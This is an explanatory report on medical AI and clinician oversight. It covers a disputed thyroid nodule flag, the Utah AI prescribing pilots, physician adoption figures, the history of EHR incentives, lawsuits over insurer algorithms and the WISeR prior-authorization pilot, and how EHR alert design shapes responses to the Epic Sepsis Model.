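# Human oversight and clinician autonomy in the use of medical AI

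## Medical AI tools, clinician autonomy and human oversight

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of care, such as reading a scan, writing up a consultation, estimating a patient's risk or answering a medical question. In most uses, the software's output goes to a clinician rather than directly to the patient. "Clinician" here means anyone licensed to give care: doctors, nurses, physician assistants, and Kenya's clinical officers. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people with the necessary knowledge and authority check, correct or stop an AI system. Clinician autonomy is a clinician's freedom to use their own judgement in deciding on care, including whether to use a tool or reject its advice.

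### A disputed thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It uses a case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck, by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

Accepting the flag usually means a biopsy, in which the clinician draws cells from the nodule through a fine needle. A test that catches cancers but raises many false alarms can lead to repeat imaging, biopsies, samples that pathologists cannot classify, and surgery the patient may not have needed, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* cites a retrospective study in which up to half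 of the biopsied nodules were benign, and some patients with benign nodules still had part or all of the thyroid removed.

Rejecting the flag is an override, a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation. The endocrinologist must then take time to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay. Accepting the flag mainly burdens the patient and whoever pays for the care, but much of the burden of overriding it falls on the clinician, which gives an unsure clinician a reason to accept that is unrelated to the nodule.

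The low rate of cancer among nodules also makes an AI tool's flags harder to judge. *The Performance of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1* reports that ultrasound finds nodules in up to 60% of healthy adults, that 90% to 95% of nodules are benign, and that most of the cancers grow slowly. A hypothetical tool might catch 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of benign nodules. Among 1,000 nodules, 70 of them malignant, it would flag 63 cancers and 186 benign nodules. About three in four flags would be false alarms, but a clinician who overrode every flag would miss 63 cancers.

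*The AI "goalkeeper"*, from *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public*, describes AI as a way to prevent unnecessary biopsies. However, thyroid AI tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are not yet widely used, according to the American Association of Clinical Endocrinology (AACE, 2026).

### The main kinds of tool

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to document care, place orders, and receive messages and alerts. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that processes and generates text. LLMs power chatbots, note-writing tools and diagnostic assistants.

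| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Vital signs, test results and other data from the EHR | A probability or an alert, for example for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) | The clinician or ward team |
| Image reader | An X-ray, scan or ultrasound image | A mark on a suspicious area, or a rating | The clinician reading the image |
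| LLM diagnostic assistant | A clinician's question or description of a case | Possible diagnoses or treatments, often with references | The clinician who asked |
| Ambient scribe | The sound of the consultation | A draft clinical note | The clinician, who edits and signs it |
| Message draft | A patient's message, often with parts of the EHR | A draft reply | The clinician, then the patient |
| Patient chatbot | The patient's own questions, symptoms or results | Advice or an explanation | The patient |

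One doctor may use several of these tools in a morning. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described his hospital rounds in KFF's *AI: As Much Peril As Promise?* (2026). With the patient's permission, he runs an ambient scribe on his phone. He clicks a button in the EHR to summarize the patient's past record, which he says is longer than *Moby Dick* for one patient in five. For a puzzling case, he consults OpenEvidence, an LLM assistant for clinicians, much as he once hoped to catch a specialist in the hallway.

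AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the common effect on clinicians as a change from decision-maker to reviewer. Whether the output is a mark on a chest X-ray, a sepsis warning or a drafted message, the clinician becomes "the final filter". The information clinicians have for checking the output varies widely. A radiologist can look at the same image as the software, and a doctor correcting an AI scribe's note was in the room. A nurse who receives a risk score may have only the score and the patient to go on. When a patient uses a chatbot, there may be no clinician checking its answers.

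Regulation also varies. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, whereas risk scores in emergency departments are often unregulated local products, and many of the general-purpose LLMs used in primary care are also unregulated.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can step in. With the human *out of* the loop, the AI acts and nobody routinely checks individual cases.

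Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call that last arrangement "automated", but note that it still involves people, because the system refers cases that meet preset criteria to them. They also describe silent deployment, in which a hospital runs a tool in the background and hides the output from staff, to compare its predictions with what happened to patients. A single tool can move between these settings. A model that predicts deterioration may prompt a clinician to consider treatment, start a protocol that staff review later, or trigger a low-risk action by itself. Poursoltan and colleagues write that keeping a human in the loop may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses, and they do not assume that tools should become more automated over time.

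*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, finds no standard terminology, so it is safer to ask who looks at what, and when, than to rely on the label.

A pilot in Utah reduces physician oversight of an AI prescribing app in stages. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's app has prescribed acne treatments there, choosing from eight topical medicines after scanning the patient's face and taking a medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out (human in the loop). For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly (human on the loop). After that, a physician reviews at least 10% each month, so up to 90% may never be reviewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement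 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, has less human oversight. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, after which the AI renews prescriptions alone unless it refers a case to a doctor.

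### Clinician freedom, patient freedom and safety

Arguments about oversight often run together the clinician's freedom to decide, the patient's freedom to decide, and the use of review to catch errors. The thyroid case shows that these are separate. The endocrinologist is free to reject the flag. One patient may want the biopsy for peace of mind, while another may prefer watching a slow-growing lump to risking an operation. If the endocrinologist settles the disagreement with the software without telling the patient, the patient has no say in it. Whether the endocrinologist's review makes care safer depends on whether the clinician or the tool is right more often when they disagree.

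Being free to override an AI tool does not by itself make a clinician good at checking it. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises four conditions that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name for review to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. A clinician with complete authority but only a few seconds for each alert may still catch very few errors. Conversely, a hospital that required a colleague to confirm every override might prevent some errors but would reduce the individual clinician's autonomy.

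Patients can opt out of medical AI only if they know it is being used. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes, one participant wanted to be able to "opt in or opt out at any time", and another thought some single decisions could go ahead without human oversight. Yet doctors often consult AI without patients realising it, according to an NBC News report cited in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. Requiring human review can also limit patients' freedom, because someone who would happily accept an AI's choice of acne cream must instead find and pay for an appointment.

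*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* observes that "oversight" means different things to patients and clinicians. Patients tend to ask for a physician's oversight as a reason to trust medical AI, while for clinicians it raises the question of who is liable.

### How tools arrive, and who pays

Some tools, such as OpenEvidence, spread because clinicians choose them. Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned in a meeting with the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors were already regular users, according to a New York Times article that ran in the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?*. The app is free to verified US physicians. Advertisers, many of them drug companies, pay to appear during the few seconds before an answer loads, and the company says it shows advertisements on 5% of questions. According to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi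 di OpenEvidence* (2026), the company expects $400 million to $500 million in advertising income this year.

The clinician gets a fast, free answer, the patient benefits if the answer is good, and the advertiser reaches a doctor who may be about to prescribe. The hospital may not know that the tool is being used, a situation known as "shadow AI". Such tools can also be funded without advertising. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, UpToDate, an older reference service that now has an AI chatbot, does not take targeted drug advertisements.

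Institutions buy and install other tools. Denver Health tried an ambient scribe from Nabla with 50 clinicians over eight weeks, then offered it across the system through its EHR, and more than 400 clinicians adopted it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Denver Health's AI pilot cuts clinician workload*, which is based on a press release, reports that the pilot cut note-typing by 40% and after-hours work by 13%. Scribes save clinicians time and may also increase the institution's income. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry that scribes inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses and more complex care. If they do, insurers, and eventually the people who pay premiums, would bear part of the cost.

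Management chooses the AI tools, and physicians want a say in the choice. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 55% of physicians wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it.

Patients may also bring AI into their care themselves, by asking a chatbot about symptoms before a visit or about test results after one. They also choose, and usually pay for, apps that prescribe directly. Nolla's costs about $5 a month in the Utah pilot, excluding medicine, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Patients get cheaper and quicker access, and companies get a fee or, possibly, an audience for advertising. Clinicians often do not know that their patients have used these tools. In the same AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably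 using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

A hospital can adopt an AI tool after its doctors have already chosen to use it. Mount Sinai's doctors had already chosen OpenEvidence when Mount Sinai announced in March 2026 that it would link to the tool from its electronic health record, though without giving the company access to patient data.

### How many clinicians use AI

The most quoted figure comes from the AMA's survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, states that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full report defines the 81% as "any awareness or use", combining the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so the comparable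 figures are 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The 2026 figure is still nearly double that of 2023, although the list of uses also grew from 15 to 17 between the last two surveys.

To count as a user, a physician had only to tick one item on the list. The most common were these:

| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
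| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this is reading and paperwork. But the 17% for diagnosis may understate AI's part in clinical decisions, because a doctor who asks OpenEvidence how to treat a patient could reasonably tick "summaries of medical research" instead.

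A study in *JAMA* examined 271 million OpenEvidence queries from 952,008 US clinicians. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. By June 2026, the average active user sent 39.5 queries a month, or about two each working day. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research.

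Other surveys report lower use. Doximity, a professional network, found that 63% of its physician members were using AI in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. In a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries by the publisher Elsevier, 49% said they use AI for work. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 56% of those users frequently or always use general tools such as ChatGPT. A fair estimate is that half to three-quarters of clinicians use AI, depending on the country and the question asked.

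### Two questions

Use on this scale makes two questions urgent. The first is whom the tools should serve: patients, clinicians, or the institutions that buy them. Wachter gives the example of two cancer treatments, one costing $20,000 and the other $200,000. The more expensive one extends life by six months on average and cures one patient in a hundred. Which treatment an AI tool should recommend depends on values and incentives, and someone has to decide how to set the tool before any clinician sees its advice.

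Another question is when human review improves AI advice. Clinicians may catch the software's errors, or they may discard correct advice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform clinicians with access to the same AI. It also notes that such tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

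## How records rules, employers and insurers bring tools into clinical work

Other people have usually made several decisions about an AI tool before a clinician decides whether to use it. Many of these tools run inside or alongside the electronic health record, which American clinicians use largely because Congress first paid them to do so and then cut payments to those who did not.

### Payments, then penalties

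Congress passed the HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health) in February 2009 as part of its economic stimulus. The act subsidized hospitals and doctors that adopted a certified electronic health record (EHR) and made "meaningful use" of it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three stages of increasingly demanding standards for meaningful use, the first with 15 core objectives for clinicians. Payments began in 2011. According to *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing*, the act also set a penalty for those who had not adopted a certified system by 2015, starting at 1% of Medicare payments and rising to 3% over three years.

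*Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) among nonfederal hospitals was 9.4% in 2008 and 83.8% in 2015. The 2008 figure counts only hospitals that had all ten components of a "basic" system. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* says that more than 95% of hospitals and almost 90% of clinics now have an EHR, and that incentive payments have totaled more than $30 billion.

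Some hospitals would have bought electronic health record (EHR) systems without HITECH payments. To account for this, researchers writing in *Health Affairs* compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. Healthcare Dive reports that yearly gains in EHR use rose from 3.2% to 14.2% at eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% at ineligible ones. The program plausibly explains the difference between those two increases, about eight percentage points a year. The researchers suggested that HITECH could be a model for spreading other new technologies, but they also warned of continuing problems with usability and data exchange between systems.

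The rules also affected what users had to do in the software. To earn the payments, providers had to record specified patient data, exchange information, report quality measures and use clinical decision support, which is software that gives information or advice about a particular patient's care. If a program counts the patients whose smoking status is on record, for example, the vendor builds a field for it, because free-text notes are hard to count, and the employer has someone fill it in. *Forecasting the Maturation* notes that hospitals adopted the functions the rules required before more advanced ones. Certifiers tested each product before installation, but the program's checks after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness*. Software could therefore pass certification and still work badly on a real ward.

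Billing rules that tie the fee for a visit to what the note documents give clinicians a reason to write more, which produces what doctors call "note bloat". Sutter Health, a California health system, has tackled the problem by teaching physicians that they can bill by time instead, as Berg (2025) reports in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*.

### Hours in the record

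Researchers have measured the resulting workload by timing doctors at work and by analyzing EHR logs, which record each user's activity automatically. The American Hospital Association's *Physicians spend nearly twice as much time on EHR/desk work as patients* describes a 2016 study in which doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and desk work, plus another one to two hours on data entry at night. A log study the following year found that primary care physicians spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the EHR. Clerical tasks took up 44% of that time, according to Medical Xpress' *Doctors spend half of workday in the electronic health record* (2017).

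During the COVID-19 pandemic, primary care physicians at one academic center spent about 30 more minutes in the health record per eight-hour clinic day than before it, a rise of 7.8%, according to Digital Health Insights' *No, common solutions aren't working* (2024).

The broadest measurement comes from *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed logs from 200,081 US physicians between November 2021 and April 2022. Physicians averaged 5.8 hours of active EHR use for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. Anesthesiologists averaged 2.5 hours and endocrinologists 7.7. These hours did not all come out of scheduled patient time, because about 42% of EHR time across all specialties fell outside clinic hours, either around the working day or on days with no appointments.

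In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers that introduced ambient scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Before the centers introduced them, clinicians who later adopted a scribe averaged 7.4 hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours, and the rest averaged 7.0. The scribes saved only about 13 minutes. Both baseline averages are higher than the national average of 5.8 hours, but they do not show that the burden has grown, because the five centers are not typical of American practice.

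Emergency departments show a similar pattern. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, shadowed 20 physicians in one department for one shift each. The typical physician spent 34% of the shift at the computer and 27% with patients. The observations date from 2019, before clinics used LLM tools.

In the AMA's survey for 2024, 22.5% of physicians reported more than eight hours of EHR work outside normal working hours, up from 20.9% a year earlier, even though the average physician workweek had shortened slightly to 57.8 hours. Berg's article presents AI scribes and AI-drafted messages as ways to reduce this load, so hospitals now offer AI partly to relieve work that earlier software created.

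### From purchase to the clinician's screen

Employers choose the software for most American physicians. *Why physician-led AI adoption is essential for health care* (Uwah, 2026) cites figures showing that 77.6% of physicians work for hospitals, health systems or other corporate owners. In 2024, 35.4% had an ownership stake in their practice, down from 53.2% in 2012.

The five academic centers all used an EHR from Epic and added an AI scribe from Ambience, Nuance or Abridge. Each center then decided which clinicians were eligible. Some set no restrictions, while others considered how many patients a clinician saw or asked leaders to nominate people. At four of the five centers, eligible clinicians then opted in.

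Take-up varied widely. At Emory Healthcare, 54% of the clinicians in the study had a scribe, compared with 7% at Mass General Brigham. Rotenstein and colleagues could measure use for 1,357 adopters, and 780 of them used the scribe for fewer than half of their notes. Most of the clinicians could decline the tool, and those who accepted it could evidently leave it switched off.

Other hospitals activate a tool for everyone at once. In The Atlantic's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals* (2026), a pathologist describes an email from hospital administrators announcing that an "AI-powered clinical reasoning tool" was now available. The pathologist had lost count of such announcements, and the Food and Drug Administration had approved none of the products for medical use. The hospital encouraged staff to use them but did not require it, and gave a generic warning that AI can make mistakes. Staff who first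 learn of a tool when it goes live can choose whether to use it but have no say in the hospital's decision to offer it.

Clinicians often get little training in new AI tools. Gary Wietecha, a physician and chief medical officer of a health technology company, writes in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Clinicians fear AI is the new EHR. Let’s not prove them right* (2026) that too many organizations roll out AI tools system-wide and leave staff to work out how to use them. He would start with a small group of willing clinicians and have them teach their colleagues. Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi lets its physicians choose whether to use ambient scribes, and many have opted in, according to the American Medical Association.

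Wietecha also describes opposition from nursing unions across the United States, and says a major reason is nurses' fear that employers want to replace them with AI. A union that won a guarantee against layoffs would still need a separate contract clause to give its members the right to disregard a risk score they think is wrong.

The rollouts described here mostly relied on opt-in access or encouragement, but clinicians can still face indirect pressure to use the tools. At the five academic centers, clinicians who adopted scribes completed about half a visit more each week, which Rotenstein and colleagues valued at $167 per clinician per month. If an employer raised everyone's visit targets because of such gains, a clinician who preferred to write notes unaided would have to work faster or longer.

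### Insurers' algorithms

An insurer's algorithm puts a different kind of pressure on clinicians by influencing whether the insurer will pay for a treatment they have already chosen. The treating clinician cannot override the result and can only appeal or help the patient appeal.

Much of this happens through prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare for older and disabled Americans, made nearly 50 million such decisions and refused 3.2 million requests. Only about 12% of the refusals led to an appeal, but more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In a 2024 American Medical Association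 survey that Uwah cites, 29% of physicians said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients.

**nH Predict.** The best-known lawsuit concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) summarizes the central allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care that patient should need.

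According to internal documents reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target effectively makes the prediction an instruction, regardless of who is formally responsible for the decision.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often misreport this as a "90% error rate". On the complaint's figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. Still, an insurer that loses about 90% of appeals has good reason to examine the unchallenged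 denials.

The case has not reached trial. In February 2025 a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. The plaintiffs are now seeking to represent a class of patients, and the court has given them until September 14, 2026 to submit expert evidence on that question.

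Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. A separate complaint against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let company doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor was involved in every denial but had no time to assess any of them. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked a California court to certify a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

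**Medicare's WISeR pilot.** Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. CMS argues that these services are prone to fraud, waste or low value, and cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending. Refusing a procedure that would not help saves money and spares the patient its risks.

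The payment method is contentious. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) explains that the companies receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial and withholds the company's fee for any case the patient wins on appeal. The loss of fees is a weak safeguard if few patients appeal. At the Medicare Advantage rates above, only about one denial in ten would be reversed, and the company would keep its fee for the rest. Poor quality scores cut a company's payments by just 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS.

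The same records describe a chaotic start. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says that companies should reply within three days. Before the launch, another company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was finished. Hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

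WISeR reduced steroid injections by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5% in its first six months, relative to trends in other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that the required clinician review offers enough protection, because busy reviewers may defer to the software. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

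WISeR is due to continue until the end of 2031. Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to repeal it in July 2026, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The current stopgap spending law expires on December 11, which gives opponents another opportunity to stop the program.

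In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy against using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. The association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* also calls for reviewers with appropriate expertise, regular audits, and disclosure of the clinical logic and data behind each denial. The policy commits the AMA to lobby for these measures but does not bind insurers.

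Washington, Texas and Arizona have laws that forbid using AI alone to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. To stop the one-second reviews alleged against Cigna, a law would have to require a clinician to examine the patient's case, not just sign the decision.

Federal rules concentrate on speed and transparency. CMS now requires the insurers it regulates to decide urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and to publish their figures. They must also accept electronic requests from January 1, 2027. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports that few are prepared to do so. On December 2, 2026, the House passed a bill to standardize electronic prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and increase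 oversight of it. The bill is now before the Senate, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026).

### The case for and against mandates

Opponents of compulsory tools point to the EHR. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, argues that its fundamental flaw was that physicians were left out of its design, development and deployment. In Robeznieks' *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*, Ehrenfeld recalls a surgery resident helping an 81-year-old patient sit up and lean over her gurney to complete a consent form on a wheeled computer, when a signature pad would have been much easier. The people who buy such a system rarely have to use it at a bedside, and if staff cannot refuse it, the vendor can keep the contract without fixing it. Ehrenfeld wants those who mandate a tool to share responsibility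 for the harm it does, which would give buyers a reason to test it first.

Uwah similarly argues that physicians who do not shape a technology early inherit one built around other people's priorities. She runs a company that sells hospitals an AI tool for dealing with insurers, so she has a commercial interest in AI adoption, but the insurance cases support her point about priorities. Whoever pays for a tool can set its targets, and a target of matching predicted lengths of stay leaves little room for a doctor who thinks a particular patient needs another week.

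The case for mandates is strongest for shared records. One hospital's electronic records help another hospital only if both keep them and their systems can exchange data. A doctor who can see last year's heart scan has less reason to order another, and *The Effect of Adoption* cites a study in which 55% of Medicare beneficiaries had a repeat echocardiogram within three years. Without a mandate, few hospitals had bought a full system by 2008. But mandates did not guarantee the benefit, because many hospitals that bought systems still struggled to exchange data.

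That argument applies to only some AI tools. An ambient scribe can draft a note for one doctor whether or not other doctors use one. A sepsis alert is more like a shared record, because a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist may all need to respond to the same warning.

For tools that give advice, supporters of mandates argue instead that patients are harmed when a clinician ignores a correct warning, and that patients seldom get to choose a clinician who would heed it. This is a serious objection to leaving the choice to individual clinicians, but its strength depends on evidence that the tool is right more often than the clinicians who disagree with it. A hospital may introduce a tool without such evidence for its own patients.

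A hospital with good evidence about a tool must still decide what to require of clinicians. It could require them to look at the tool's output before deciding, which takes time but leaves the decision with them. It could also reward or discipline them according to how often they agree with the tool. Every override would then count against the clinician, including those that protected a patient from the tool's mistake.

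## How electronic health record design shapes clinicians' choices

Even when clinicians are free to reject a tool's advice, a hospital's EHR settings affect how often they do. These settings determine which patients trigger a warning, whether the warning blocks the screen, which orders are already filled in, and how many clicks it takes to reject the advice.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score for sepsis, is a good example because hundreds of hospitals use it and several research teams have tested it. Its maker, Epic, is the largest supplier of EHRs to US hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41.3% in 2025. An early warning could save lives, since each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality (Dutta, McMurry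 and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

### One score, from data entry to log

Epic's sepsis model calculates its score from data that staff enter for other reasons. Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, uses a patient's age, diagnoses, test results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications, among other things. Epic chose these inputs, but nurses, doctors and laboratories supply them, so the score is only as current as their last entry. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the score during the first hour of a patient's stay until a complete blood count is back. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan began during that period, so staff had to spot them without the score.

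Old chart entries can also trigger unnecessary alerts. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician described patients whose charts list an opioid allergy because the drugs once made them itch. Every new opioid order then brings up an allergy warning, and the doctor has to explain again that the allergy is not real.

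Epic's software recalculates the sepsis score every 15 minutes. Many other alerts appear only when staff take an action chosen by the hospital, such as opening a chart or entering an order. Timing affects whether anyone reads the alert. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update something else at that moment.

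The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage risk, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more cases but interrupts staff more often. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The right threshold differs between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A patient with a score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert in two of them but not in the other two.

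Hospital committees also choose how a warning looks, within the options the vendor provides. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the clinician must answer or acknowledge. A passive alert, such as a colored flag beside the patient's name, lets the clinician keep working. Pop-ups break the clinician's concentration, while flags are easy to miss. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 51.1 million alert events in Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023. About 93% were passive or never appeared on a screen, and the other 3.7 million were interruptive.

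Pop-ups usually suggest a next step, and their designers decide how much of it to prepare in advance. A sepsis alert might open a set of orders for blood cultures and antibiotics with the boxes already ticked, or it might only prompt the doctor to agree or disagree. One Brigham clinician complained of alerts that prompt for agreement and then leave the doctor to find the earlier screen and fix the problem, and said the best ones "bring up the order for you". Ready-made orders save time, but they also make it easier to accept a wrong alert.

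Declining an AI recommendation may take one click, a reason from a menu or a typed explanation, depending on what the hospital requires. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that extra documentation can make following a recommendation seem safer, the same pressure that the endocrinologist faced over the thyroid nodule. A busy doctor may also pick whichever reason comes first in the menu, so the hospital's records may not show why doctors declined.

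The EHR logs each alert, who received it and how they responded. Managers can search the log for faulty alerts, as Mayo did, or for clinicians who override too often. A high override rate could mean that the alert is faulty or that clinicians are dismissing good advice, and managers can tell which only if they know how often the alert is right.

### The arithmetic of a sepsis alert

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of version 1 in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without it (its specificity). Patel and colleagues' review gives the same figures.

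Rounding the sepsis rate to 7%, 1,000 hospital stays would divide like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

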